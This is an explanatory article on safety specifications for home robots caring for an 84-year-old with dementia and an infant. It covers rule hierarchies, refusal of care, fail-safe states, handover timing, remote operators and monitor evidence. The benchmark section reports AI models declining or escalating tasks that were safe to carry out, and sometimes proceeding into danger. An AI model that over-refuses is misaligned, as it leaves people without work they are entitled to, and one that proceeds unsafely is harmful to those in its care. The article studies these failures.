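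For care, the benchmark's bigger weakness is that it mostly leaves out harm by omission. It tests whether an instruction is acceptable, but a robot has to notice without instruction that a baby has gone quiet. Google DeepMind's example of the child near an electrical outlet is closer to what care requires, because the model has to spot the danger for itself.

Other researchers have since moved the checking outside the robot's main model. Qin, Luan and colleagues compared several such methods in 1,000 simulated trials in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026). Filtering actions through a constitution before they began worked as well as the other ways of checking in advance. But only their continuous monitor detected when conditions changed partway through an action, and it cut the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to about 22%. A care robot needs this kind of monitoring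 as well as advance checks, because carrying a mug across an empty room can become unsafe if a toddler runs in. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to SLEEC rules.

### When nobody foresaw the situation

Suppose the 84-year-old steps onto the balcony in January and the door locks behind them. The robot is indoors and could open it.

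The prohibition "Never open an outside door" would stop a persuasive stranger from talking their way in, which is its purpose. It would also make the robot leave the person in its care out in the cold if they were locked out.

A robot with only conditional rules does nothing, because no rule mentions balconies. Engineers can at least see why it did nothing and add a rule to every robot the next day. Townsend and colleagues accept that no set of rules will ever be complete.

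A model interpreting the principle "Keep the person safe" would probably open the door, but a model that reasons this freely might also open the front door to a stranger who says they are freezing.

A care robot needs prohibitions, conditional rules and principles. Prohibitions suit acts that can do irreversible harm and almost never have a good reason, and they work best when they name the harm. For example, "Never let in anyone the household has not approved" keeps strangers out but still allows the robot to open the door for a resident stuck on the balcony. Conditional rules suit foreseeable emergencies and refusals. Principles should cover the situations that no rule addresses, but there the robot may only take actions that someone can easily undo, and it must tell the caregiver what it did.

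The robot also needs an order of priority, or it may simply obey whoever spoke last. A reasonable order for the elder household is:

1. The prohibitions, which neither the family nor a remote operator can lift.
2. Emergency calls. A robot that the person sends away during a fire can leave the room and still call the fire service.
3. The older person's refusal of anything the robot is doing to them or near them.
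4. Limits that the daughter has set on the robot's tasks.
5. Requests from the older person, then from the daughter, then from other adults.

The engineering association IEEE has a project on AI-driven machines in elder care that includes "ethical safety protocols", so some of this may eventually become standard. Until the project produces something specific, whoever writes the specification has to settle the hard cases. The rules below are proposals, and reasonable people will reject some of them.

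### Refusal, restraint and locked doors

> When the person refuses care, the robot stops and does not pressure them. If they refuse a medicine on the doctor's critical list, the robot tells them it will inform the daughter and does so at once.

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, set out rules for a hypothetical care robot whose patient refuses medicine. If the medicine is critical and urgent, the robot gives it despite the refusal and calls for support within a minute. If the medicine is critical but less urgent, the robot has two hours to do the same. It accepts a refusal of something like a vitamin, but calls for support after ten refusals in a row. They present these rules as an illustration and have yet to consult doctors, carers or patients.

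Their concern is serious. Someone who refuses an asthma inhaler because they have forgotten what it is for could die, and it seems hollow to call that autonomy. But giving medicine to an unwilling person takes force, and nobody knows how hard a robot can safely hold a frail adult. The robot may also be wrong about whether the person has already had the dose. Because of the danger, a human should get there quickly. If a dose can't wait 25 minutes, another adult should be in the house when it is due.

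> The robot never holds, corners or locks in an adult. If the person heads for the front door and seems confused, the robot offers the walking frame and a coat, suggests ringing the daughter, and alerts her.

The robot should talk to a confused person who is heading into danger, but it should not grab them or lock them in. Grabbing someone with a walking frame could easily cause the fall the robot is trying to prevent, and a person behind a locked door can die in a fire. Confining an adult is also a grave step in law, and families shouldn't be able to take it through an app. A robot that only talks may look negligent beside a human carer, who would take a confused person's arm before they walked into traffic. A person who often wanders off therefore needs human company and is outside this robot's permitted conditions. In a home with a baby, stair gates should limit where the baby can go.

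### Truth and privacy

> The robot never tells the person something false in order to comfort or steer them. It need not volunteer painful facts.

Suppose the 84-year-old asks when their wife, who died years ago, is coming home. The robot might reply that they seem to be missing her and ask what she was like. If they ask outright whether she is dead, it gently says yes and offers to ring the daughter.

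A rule against lying forbids the robot to tell a person with dementia that a dead relative is at the shops, as many carers would. These carers have watched someone hear of the same death for the third time in a week and grieve as if it were news, and they think a kind lie does less harm. Sometimes they are probably right, and the rule will cause some pain that a lie would have avoided. But a person with mild dementia may see through the lie, or wait up for the relative. And once a robot may lie for comfort, a family member can have it promise a visit that will never happen, and its maker can have it say that it will be sad if the subscription ends. Family members remain free to tell the lie themselves. As the dementia gets worse, the rule becomes harder to defend, so the family should review it along with the robot's other permissions.

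> While the person washes or undresses, the robot waits outside with its cameras off. If it hears a fall or a call for help, or if nobody answers its knock, it goes in, uses its cameras only to find its way, and opens a voice-only line. It sends video only if the person agrees or cannot answer.

Townsend and colleagues chose voice-only calls for their dressing robot for the same reason, since a user who needs help may be undressed. The rule also means the bathroom need not be a no-go zone.

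Bathrooms are hard and slippery, and a camera would detect a silent fall sooner than a knock on the door. Some people will accept a camera for that reason, and they should be able to choose one. Others will find even a robot that only listens intrusive, and they can shut it out and wear a waterproof alarm pendant instead.

### Signs of abuse

> If the robot detects violence in progress, it calls the emergency services. If it notices possible signs of abuse, it asks the person in private whether they want help and passes its record to a trained reviewer outside the family. It never alerts the relative it suspects.

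The robot normally reports to the older person's daughter, who could be the person hurting her parent. Reports of suspected abuse therefore need a separate route that she can't switch off.

Families may reasonably fear a robot that reports them for abuse, especially since an 84-year-old who falls will often have bruises. Suppose abuse occurs in 1% of households, and the robot flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 households it would flag 90 real cases and 495 innocent families, so about 85% of its warnings would be false. These rates are invented, but for any rare problem most warnings will be false unless the detector is extremely accurate.

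A person has to review the signs before anyone contacts the authorities. The reviewer can also consider whether a capable adult has said they don't want help. When the robot is looking after a baby, who can't answer its question, the record goes straight to the reviewer. Some families will still unplug the robot. The maker should tell buyers about the rule before they pay.

### Conflicting orders and children's commands

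> The daughter may limit what the robot does, but she may not use it to limit what her parent does.

Under this rule, she can forbid the robot to fetch whisky, but she can't have it take the glass out of her parent's hand, hide the bottle or report each drink to her without her parent's knowledge.

The daughter might answer that she is responsible for her parent, pays the bills and knows when her parent isn't thinking clearly. If her parent can't make a particular decision, a professional should assess that and write the result into the care plan, rather than leaving the robot to infer it from an argument about whisky.

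The parent could also object to the daughter's limits on the robot. Someone who needs both hands for a walking frame can't easily carry a drink, so if the daughter tells the robot not to fetch one, she has in effect banned it. The robot should therefore tell the parent about every limit the daughter sets, so that the parent can argue about it with her.

> Any child may stop the robot's movements, but none may start a task, change a setting or cancel a call for help. The robot checks whenever a child reports danger.

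An infant's older siblings or a visiting grandchild will give the robot orders. A four-year-old may tell it to pick up the baby, and an adult's permission for the robot to do housework shouldn't cover that. The last sentence of the rule matters because a child may be the only person able to tell the robot that their grandfather won't wake up.

This may seem too strict for a sensible nine-year-old who wants a glass of water, so parents could approve a few harmless tasks for a named child. Robots will misjudge ages, and an adult with a high voice will resent having to prove their age. If the robot is unsure, it can still do the harmless tasks and ask for a code before doing any others.

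### What the robot must never do, and what it must do

No instruction, emergency or software update should allow a robot with roughly today's abilities to:

- hold, corner or lock in an adult, or force care on anyone
- agree to babysit
- pick up, carry or feed a baby, or put anything in its cot
- bathe anyone, or lift someone who has fallen
- handle medicines
- open a stair gate or a lock that protects a child
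- lie to the person in its care, or pose as a human
- send images of an undressed person to anyone who is not responding to an emergency
- silence an alarm, block a call for help or alter its own records

Some of these rules will occasionally give the wrong result. A rule against carrying infants, for example, would be wrong in a house fire if the robot could carry the baby out. But today's robots would probably drop babies far more often than they rescued them, and a manufacturer with better evidence can ask for the rule to be changed.

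Duties to act can include only things the robot is able to do, so "Clear the baby's airway" is missing from the table.

| When | The robot must |
|---|---|
| It is alone with a baby | Call the parent, then other named adults, until one arrives |
| The baby keeps crying and no adult has come | Stay out of reach, play the parent's live voice and ask the nearest named adult to go in |
| Someone may be choking or unconscious | Call the emergency services on loudspeaker, then the caregiver |
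| The older person is on the floor | Follow the fall rule, stay within hearing and keep the line open |
| The smoke alarm sounds | Call the fire service, tell everyone to leave and keep clear of the exit |
| The older person refuses or misses a critical medicine | Tell the daughter, and tell the person that it is doing so |
| It has spilt, dropped or broken something | Warn people away, then clear it up or report it |
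| The older person asks for a human | Connect them to one |
| It can no longer see, move or connect | Say so aloud, and let the separate alarm alert the caregiver |

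## Deciding when to stop, continue or call a person

Most of these duties depend on the robot working properly. When a motor fails or the software can't interpret the camera images, the robot has to stop, carry on or call someone. Stopping, the usual choice for industrial machines, can leave the person in its care in danger.

### When stopping is the hazard

If someone reaches into a packaging machine, a sensor cuts the power and the machine coasts to a halt, which ends the danger. Engineers call such a machine fail-passive because its safe state needs no power or software. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it is built to be fail-operational, with enough spare engines and backup systems to keep flying after a fault. A hospital ventilator can't safely stop either, so it has a battery to keep it running if the mains power fails.

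A two-legged robot behaves more like the aircraft than the packaging machine, because cutting its power makes it fall. Its safe state is standing still, which takes working motors, sensors and balance software. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe this problem as a "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

To find exactly what is missing from the safety case for stopping a humanoid, Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a work cell around a Unitree G1, a small humanoid that moved one-inch cubes along a conveyor. A light curtain across the opening and an emergency button were connected to a safety controller, which sent the robot a wireless command to stop. Engineers can calculate how often such parts fail dangerously. In a conventional Siemens emergency stop, the stages that detect the button press and decide to stop have a combined rate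 of about six dangerous failures in a billion hours. Two switches then cut the power. A humanoid can't use those switches because it would fall without power, so it has to rely on balance software, and nobody has a failure rate for that software. The researchers therefore don't claim that their cell is certifiable from end to end.

Some positions are also worse than others to stop in. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) points out that making a robot stop upright during a fast run or sharp turn can do more harm than a controlled fall. Its method stopped a simulated G1 successfully from 96.4% of about 180,000 unfamiliar starting positions, so about one stop in 28 failed. A controlled fall may be a reasonable last resort in an empty factory bay, but in a living room that depends on whether the robot could land on someone.

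A wheeled robot can lose power without falling, but its arms may go limp while holding a baby. If it stops moving beside someone who is choking, that person may die even though the robot has injured nobody.

### A safe state for each task

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, offer a precise way to think about this. They give the robot a backup controller that takes over in an emergency and brings it to a "minimum risk condition". The term comes from car safety, where the usual example is a car that has pulled over to the roadside. For any moment *x* during a task, they define:

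*V*(*x*) = the probability that the backup controller, starting from *x*, reaches the minimum risk condition within a time limit and never enters an unsafe state on the way

The robot can stop safely at *x* if *V*(*x*) is at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.99. Sun and colleagues simulated emergency stops from many moments of a task, trained a neural network to predict which would succeed, and tried the network on a real G1. A monitor like this can trigger the stop before the robot reaches a position from which it can no longer stop safely.

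Their minimum risk condition is standing with both feet on the ground and both arms raised alongside the body. A robot that took this posture while holding a baby would probably drop the baby. The posture suits their purpose, and they limit their method to a known task and environment. But their unsafe states, such as falls and forbidden collisions, mostly concern the robot. In care, the minimum risk condition also has to leave the person somewhere they can wait safely, and the unsafe states have to include dropping the person.

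A specification's writer can do much of this on paper by considering, for each phase of a task, what would happen if the robot froze, lost power or lost its connection. For each failure, the writer records where the person would be, how long they could stay there, what state the robot should reach and everything that must still work for it to get there. If any phase has no reachable safe state, the maker must redesign the task or exclude it.

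| Task | If the robot freezes | Safe state | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying water through the hall | It may block the way to the bathroom | Parked at the side, with the glass in a holder | Wheels, for about ten seconds |
| Putting the glass on the side table | Its arm stays in front of the person | Arm drawn back | The arm, or joints that yield to a light push |
| Bringing the walking frame | The person is stranded | Frame within the person's reach | Wheels and grip, or a call to the daughter |
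| Watching a baby with an adult nearby | The adult may think it is still watching | Sitting still, with an alarm sounding | An alarm with its own battery |
| Holding a baby | The baby is stuck at a height | Baby on its back in an empty cot | Both arms, balance, vision and a clear route |

A robot holding a baby has a safe state, but reaching it requires nearly all the systems that might have failed. A maker could duplicate those systems, as aircraft makers do, but the extra weight would make the robot more dangerous if it fell.

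### Robots that halt when someone comes close

Stopping a robot when someone comes close is sensible in a factory but can conflict with care. Parada writes that the reasoning model in Google DeepMind's July 2026 robots can bring a robot to a safe stop if someone approaches too closely. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear.

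A robot that is sorting laundry should halt when a baby crawls towards it. But much of care happens within arm's reach, and a robot that always halts near people can't put a glass beside someone's chair. If halting suspended the whole task, including the call for help, a robot next to someone who had fallen would wait for the area to clear while the person lay on the floor.

The specification should define a halt as stopping movement only, so that the robot keeps watching, listening, speaking and calling people. It can still allow a short list of slow movements, such as drawing back an arm or backing out of a doorway.

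Simply turning off the halt during care would be reckless with current models. In *LEASH* (2026), four leading models controlled a real robot in two tasks close to a person, moving a cleaver around a hand and handing over a small knife. None completed either task safely, and in many trials the robot never started moving. Passing someone a plastic cup is easier, but a maker would need to show separately that its robot can do it safely.

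The halt is also not safety-rated, as Google DeepMind acknowledged of an earlier version. Engineers can attach a failure rate to a safety-rated stop, like the one in Siemens' conventional design. In the newer model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare or any area where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Being alone with a frail 84-year-old seems to fit that description. A maker might still use such a model to decide when a robot doing ordinary housework should slow down or ask for help, as long as a separate sensor and a conventional controller enforce the stop.

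### The time test for handover

When the robot can't deal with a problem itself, someone else has to get there in time. A handover is adequate only if:

detection + alert + answer + arrival < time to serious harm

Detection is the time the robot takes to recognise the problem, and alert is the time it takes to place the call. Answer is the time until somebody picks up and understands. Arrival is the time until a person who can help is at the scene. Because treatment also takes time, a narrow pass should be counted as a fail.

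The table uses round figures from general first-aid and emergency guidance. An emergency doctor should replace them with figures for the particular household. Except where stated, the table allows one minute in total for detection, alert and answer, which favours the robot.

| Event | Time to serious harm | Infant case: help arrives | Elder case: help arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choking, airway fully blocked | About 4 minutes | Ambulance after 8, parent after 16 | Ambulance after 8, daughter after 26 |
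| Fall | About an hour on the floor with a broken hip; about 4 minutes for a baby pinned under the robot | Ambulance after 8, parent after 16 | Daughter after 30, plus the time to detect the fall |
| Fire | As little as 2 minutes after the alarm | Fire service, rarely within 5 | Fire service, rarely within 5 |
| Lost connection | Depends on what happens next | Parent after 18 | Daughter after 28 |

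The ambulance figure assumes a seven-minute journey, England's target for the average response to the most urgent calls. For choking, every helper would arrive too late even if the emergency were detected and the call answered instantly, so better cameras and faster networks can't make either household pass. Help would have to be less than three minutes away. A neighbour with a key and first-aid training might arrive in time, and an adult in the next room almost certainly would.

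This confirms the exclusion for the baby. The 84-year-old may accept the risk, as many people who eat alone already do, but the daughter should know that the robot offers no real protection against choking.

A broken hip leaves more time. Surgeons generally aim to operate by the day after the person reaches hospital, but a long wait on a hard floor can cause pressure sores, dehydration and muscle damage. Under the fall rule, the robot may spend four minutes trying to get an answer from the person before it calls the daughter. Allowing one more minute for her to answer and 25 for her journey leaves 30 minutes of the one-hour limit for the robot to notice the fall. The specification could therefore require the robot to confirm where the person is at least every 20 minutes, knocking if they are in the bathroom. A head injury or heavy bleeding shortens the limit and requires an ambulance at once.

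Babies rarely break a hip in an ordinary fall, but a toppling robot could pin a baby to the floor. A baby whose chest can't expand has no more time than one with a blocked airway. Prevention is the only protection, so the robot must be sitting down before the baby comes near.

In a fire, the robot has to act itself because nobody outside can be relied on to arrive within two minutes. It can't safely carry a baby out, so leaving it alone with an infant is again unacceptable. It may be able to help the 84-year-old leave by waking them, bringing the walking frame and repeating the instruction to go. At 0.4 m/s, someone with a frame covers the 12 m to the front door in 30 seconds, but getting out of bed and understanding the alarm may take longer than the walk. The family should time the whole escape in a drill. If it takes more than two minutes, the person needs a sprinkler, a bedroom nearer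 the door or another adult in the house.

A lost connection injures nobody by itself, but it means that the next emergency will begin with no way to raise the alarm. The table assumes that a separate device notices the silence after two minutes and that the caregiver takes another minute to respond. The 84-year-old still has the alarm pendant during those 28 minutes, if it uses a different network. The baby has no backup alarm for 18 minutes and could choke at any point during that time.

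The test shouldn't be the only criterion, because it ignores how likely each event is. Sleeping parents also fail it, as a maker could reasonably point out, since a baby in the next room might choke silently and not be found until morning. But a sleeping parent wakes to crying or a smoke alarm and arrives within seconds. When the parent is at the pharmacy, the arrangement fails on every row, and the baby will be awake for part of the time.

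### Remote operators as emergency responders

If makers say that a remote operator can step in within seconds, driverless taxis are the best test of that claim, because their companies have run such a service at scale. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company has about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They answer requests from the vehicles but don't watch them continuously, and a specialist team handles collisions and talks to the emergency services. If a care service worked the same way, no human would be watching until the robot had detected the emergency by itself.

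One person can handle requests from 43 machines when the requests are spread out over time. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask staff to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how a spike in these requests caused a backlog, and how the delayed answers added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks.

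A care service can't suspend care for 3,000 older people the way Waymo could tell its fleet to pull over and park. Suppose the service has 70 operators, and a storm makes one robot in ten call them at the same moment. If each call takes ten minutes, the last of the 300 households waits about 40 minutes for an answer. The specification should set a maximum wait that holds even during a regional emergency. Calls to the emergency services should bypass this queue.

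Signal delay matters less than this queue, except when the operator is moving the robot. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven driverless-car companies about their remote staff. Those that answered gave average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and one gave a worst case of 500. An operator guiding an arm must wait for the picture to arrive and for the command to travel back. If each takes 250 milliseconds, a baby crawling at 0.5 m/s moves 25 cm before the arm responds. Operators shouldn't move an arm near a baby with that delay, although they could talk to someone on the floor without much trouble.

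None of the seven companies would disclose how often its remote staff step in. Anyone judging a care robot should insist on that number, because if a robot needs help ten times a day, the quality of its care depends on how good its operators are.

Operators also make mistakes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote worker, although the companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This is one reason a care robot's force limits and prohibitions bind its operators too.

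Waymo checks its staff's driving history, criminal records, drug use and colour vision. Care operators need adult and paediatric first-aid training, practice in talking to someone with dementia, and immediate access to the address and key safe code. Even a trained operator can't slap a choking baby's back over a video link. Operators can coach an adult in the room, but in both households the only person to coach is the one in trouble. Operators are most useful when someone has fallen, is confused or refuses help, and when an ambulance crew needs to get in.

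Without a network, the robot has only its onboard software. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an action model that runs on the robot, but evaluated it mainly on stationary two-armed robots and treats the risks of moving around as out of scope. A robot that loses its connection should therefore stop its chores and go to the safe state for its current task. A power cut usually disables the household's router but not the battery-powered robot, so the robot also needs a mobile connection. If that fails too, a siren can still alert the neighbours.

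### Six possible responses

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well AI models make this decision. Its 1,632 tasks are set in homes, workplaces, factories and public places. The model sees a single image in 1,092 tasks and a sequence of two to eight frames in the other 540, and must choose one of six responses. The examples here apply these responses to the two households.

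| Response | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The task is acceptable and safe as it stands | Folding towels on an empty table |
| Refuse | The goal is harmful | Locking the 84-year-old in a bedroom |
| Clarify | Something essential is missing | "Throw out the old milk", with two open cartons |
| Constrain | The task is acceptable with precautions | Carrying laundry past someone who is standing |
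| Recover | Something went wrong, without lasting harm, and the robot can fix it | Picking up a dropped spoon |
| Escalate | Only a person can make the situation safe | Someone on the floor who doesn't answer |

"Recover" and "escalate" appear only in the sequences. A decision counted as completely right if the model chose the correct response, identified the danger and proposed a workable next step. An AI judge marked the explanations and agreed with human markers about 93% of the time.

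In the results, too little caution means the model went ahead when it should have refused, asked, taken precautions or called a person. Too much caution means it did anything else when it was safe to go ahead. Each cell gives the figure for single images, then for sequences.

| Model | Completely right | Too little caution | Too much caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% / 61.5% | 4.6% / 3.4% | 49.2% / 42.1% |
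| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% / 57.2% | 6.5% / 7.0% | 41.7% / 26.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.5% / 60.9% | 5.7% / 1.8% | 52.7% / 36.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% / 52.8% | 5.2% / 10.2% | 47.0% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model | 37.3% / 13.1% | 64.7% / 23.2% | 1.9% / 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 52.2% / 27.4% | 7.0% / 0.0% | 17.4% / 71.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score of the sixteen existing models. Most of its errors were overly cautious, which is preferable in care, but it still held back in two out of five safe sequences. Several models built specifically for robots did much worse. On sequences, four of them chose the correct response less than 30% of the time, which is the score they would have got by always answering "constrain".

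Recognising a danger was easier than handling it. When GPT-6 Astra identified the risk and chose the correct response in sequences that called for precautions, its plan still failed 27.1% of the time.

For unsupervised care, the most relevant cases are those that needed a person. Claude Opus 5.5 called a person in 48 of these 53 cases, tried to fix the problem itself in three and carried on in two. Only 37 of the 53 decisions were completely right, mainly because it often misidentified the danger. A robot that calls for the wrong reason still gets somebody to the house, so 48 is arguably the fairer count. With so few cases, the true rate of calling a person could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 96%.

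Cui and colleagues also trained two small Qwen models on 40,000 safety examples. Small models are easier to run on the robot itself when the network fails. Before training, the 4B model tried to fix 52.8% of the problems that needed a person, and afterwards it tried to fix none of them. But the share of problems it handed over when it could have fixed them rose from 7.1% to 55.6%. In the 2B model, that share rose from zero to 39.4%.

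If someone can't breathe, it is better for the robot to call a person too early than too late. But calling an older person's daughter about a dropped spoon wastes her time and makes her more likely to ignore the next call.

A real robot can try to recover and escalate at the same time, so this dilemma is less sharp than it looks in the benchmark, where the model must choose one. In one example from Cui and colleagues, a robot tries three ways to open a jammed steriliser before it notifies a technician. That delay is acceptable for a steriliser, but when the time test leaves little or no margin, a care robot should call first and try its own remedy while the phone is ringing.

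### What generated video can show about a nursery

Cui and colleagues made their scenes with an AI video generator because dangerous events, such as a baby choking, are rare in robot recordings and unsafe to stage. To check the official answers, they had three experts label a sample without seeing those answers. The experts' majority label matched the official answer on 94.0% of the images and 91.7% of the sequences.

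The benchmark is good at exposing unsuitable models, because nobody should trust a model with a real hazard if it continues despite one in a clear picture.

A high score is weaker evidence. The selection process rejected frames where blur or an obstruction hid the key objects, but a real baby may be face down in a dim room behind the bars of a cot. The models received no sound, and nobody timed their reactions against a developing emergency. The reviewers were robotics specialists, who may not know how quietly a baby can choke, and the video generator may not depict it correctly either.

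A model can also work out some of the answers from the wording of the requests alone. GPT-5.6 Sol got 50.3% of the single-image decisions completely right, and still got 32.3% when Cui and colleagues removed the image and left only the text. A robot caring for a baby who starts choking would have no written request to hint at the danger.

The scores also do not predict how often a robot would raise a false alarm at home. Only 57 of the 540 sequences were safe to continue without precautions, whereas most moments in a nursery are harmless.

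Cui and colleagues plan to extend the benchmark to simulated and real robots. Until then, a maker could use it as an inexpensive first screen, then repeat the most serious scenes in poor light with a real robot and an infant mannequin, timing each run.

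## Keeping caregivers' oversight from lapsing

Every handover depends on a caregiver answering the phone and taking the call seriously. A daughter who relies too much on the robot may stop checking on her parent between calls, and a run of pointless alerts may lead her to ignore the calls too.

Caregivers' lapses in oversight have different causes. Researchers who study automation distinguish reliance (doing nothing because the device is silent) from compliance (acting when it raises an alarm). A robot that rarely gives false alarms encourages too much reliance, while frequent false alarms make caregivers less likely to comply.

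Nobody has measured either effect for home robots, but families have used baby monitors and call alarms for decades. Critics of these devices often conflate three claims: that they miss emergencies, that they don't make anyone safer, and that they make caregivers check less. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a monitor that misses half of all emergencies might still save lives, and one that detects every emergency might do harm if parents left the house because of it.

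### What monitors miss

Between 1994 and 1998, the US study CHIME followed 1,079 babies during their first six months, recording how often they stopped breathing or their hearts slowed down at home (Ramanathan, Corwin and colleagues, 2001, *Cardiorespiratory events recorded on home monitors*). Some were healthy and born at term. The others were at higher risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby.

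In 718,358 hours of monitoring, the researchers recorded 6,993 events that would have set off a conventional alarm, about one every hundred hours. These events occurred in 41% of the babies and were common even in healthy ones.

The study also recorded obstructed breaths, in which the chest moves but little or no air gets through. Of the most extreme events that included a pause in breathing, 70% also included at least three obstructed breaths. CHIME's equipment could detect these breaths, but the monitors available to parents at the time could not, according to NICHD's *Study Raises Questions About Relationship Between SIDS & Events Detected* (2001), a release from the US institute that funded the research. A robot that judges breathing by watching a baby's chest could likewise fail to notice that a baby is choking if the baby is still struggling to breathe in.

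Many newer consumer monitors measure blood oxygen through a foot sensor. In 2018 Christopher Bonafide and colleagues tested two of them, the Owlet Smart Sock 2 and the Baby Vida, on 30 babies in hospital who were not critically ill. Each baby wore a hospital-grade monitor on one foot and the two consumer monitors in turn on the other, according to NEJM Clinician. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that the Baby Vida missed low oxygen in all 14 babies who had it. The Baby Vida also showed a falsely slow pulse in 14 babies whose pulse was normal. The Owlet detected low oxygen, but inconsistently.

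Later models seem to be better, at least in easy conditions. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Smart infant monitors* (2025) describes a test of a newer Owlet sock on 21 premature or very small babies. The sock's readings agreed well with a hospital monitor overall but became less accurate when the baby moved or had low oxygen, which is when a parent most needs them.

Monitors that detect movement still have trouble with shallow breathing. Noone, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *The Accuracy of a Commercial Wearable Neonatal Home‐Monitoring Device*, put a sensor vest called the Goldilocks Suit on a baby mannequin. They pumped air in for 30 seconds and then stopped, repeating this 30 times at each of five pressures. At the pressure where it performed best, the suit detected 94% of the pauses, but at the lowest pressure, which imitates very shallow breaths, it was right only 3% of the time. The phone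 alert took between 30 and 82 seconds, and if a baby with a blocked airway has about four minutes, the longest delay would use about a third of that time.

There is good evidence that particular products miss emergencies, although the tests were small and two of them used sick or premature babies. The percentages don't measure how well a robot's cameras work, but they show why a maker should test its robot on blocked airways and shallow breaths in a dark room. A robot that does well on average over thousands of uneventful hours can still fail during the few minutes of an emergency.

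### Whether monitors make anyone safer

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) advises parents not to use home heart and breathing monitors to reduce the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS). *Sleep-Related Infant Deaths* (Moon, Carlin and Hand, 2022) gives this advice the AAP's highest grade, but notes that there are no randomised trials on SIDS, so the evidence comes from weaker kinds of study.

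*Home Cardiorespiratory Monitoring in Infants at Risk for Sudden Infant Death Syndrome*, a 2022 review, goes further and states that several studies have clearly shown monitors to be ineffective against SIDS. That seems too strong, because CHIME, which the review partly relies on, did not test whether monitoring reduces deaths.

About 3,500 American babies a year die sleep-related deaths, or roughly one in every thousand born. Even if a monitor halved this rate, a trial would need to enrol nearly 100,000 babies to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

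The review cites a study of 180,017 babies that gives a better reason for doubt. Doctors confirmed apnoea (pauses in breathing) in 163 of them, and 503 died of SIDS, but only five were in both groups. Babies with apnoea were more likely to die of SIDS, but even if monitors had saved all five, the other 498 would still have died.

Monitors look more useful when a baby has a known problem or someone trained is close by. Contemporary Pediatrics describes a study of babies with a dangerously fast heart rhythm, some of whom wore Owlet socks at home. The babies with socks had more emergency visits than those without and about as many hospital admissions, but those who wore the sock consistently had shorter stays and better heart function. In *Prevention of sudden unexpected postnatal collapse in wellbeing newborns*, hospital staff monitored 2,225 newborns during their first day. The alarms detected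 40 abnormal events, including two possible collapses in which staff quickly resuscitated the baby. The study had no comparison group, so a midwife or parent might have noticed these babies anyway. Still, an alarm could plausibly save a life in this setting, because someone who knows what to do is seconds away.

For older people, randomised trials have had disappointing results. Shorr, Chandler and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of an intervention to increase bed alarm use to prevent falls*, studied 27,672 patients in 16 nursing units of one hospital over 18 months. They trained and supported staff in half of the units to use alarms that sound when a patient gets out of bed. Staff there used alarms on about 64 of every 1,000 patient-days, compared with two in the other units, but the trial found no significant effect on falls. It was too small to rule out a modest benefit. One likely problem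 is that a bed alarm sounds when the patient is already moving, which leaves a nurse only seconds to arrive.

The English ATTILA trial tested technology in the homes of 495 people with dementia. Half received a full package of sensors and remote monitoring chosen for their needs, and the others received only basic items, such as smoke detectors and pendant alarms. Over two years, the full package did not significantly delay moves into care homes or reduce the strain on caregivers. Since both groups had some technology, the trial did not test whether a pendant alarm is better than nothing.

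A pendant also works only if someone who may be hurt, confused or embarrassed presses it. *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor* (Fleming and Brayne, 2008) followed 110 people aged over 90 for a year, and 66 of them had 265 falls. In 143 of these falls, the person was alone and couldn't get up, and in at least 40 of those they lay on the floor for an hour or more. Call alarms were widely available, but in most of the long waits the person hadn't used one. Some people thought an alarm was irrelevant to them or worried about their independence, and others had practical difficulties.

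People with severe cognitive impairment, a group that included anyone with diagnosed dementia, had about eight times the odds of a long wait on the floor. The study was small, so the true figure could be from two to 31 times. The 84-year-old is younger than these participants but has dementia, so the pendant is a weaker backup than it seems. The family should choose a pendant that also detects falls automatically and check whether the person can use it while lying on the floor.

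Alarms may still sometimes help. Two reasonable trials looked for a benefit in older people and didn't find one, but nobody has run a trial large enough to tell whether alarms help healthy babies.

### Whether caregivers check less

The AAP is concerned that parents who use monitors will become complacent and stop following its safe sleep advice. *An Update on Infant Safe Sleep Recommendations* (2022) describes how parents could let a baby sleep somewhere unsafe because the baby is being "monitored". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warns of a similar risk in *Do Not Use Unauthorized Infant Devices for Monitoring Vital Signs* (2025), that parents will wait for an alert and delay getting treatment. These expert warnings carry some weight, but they aren't measurements.

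The direct evidence is thin. One parent in *Why tech infant monitors don't really protect your baby from SIDS* (2023) found sharing a bed with a baby nerve-racking but felt better about it when the baby wore a monitor. In a survey by Owlet, 18% of users were not following safe-sleep advice, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether the monitor contributed.

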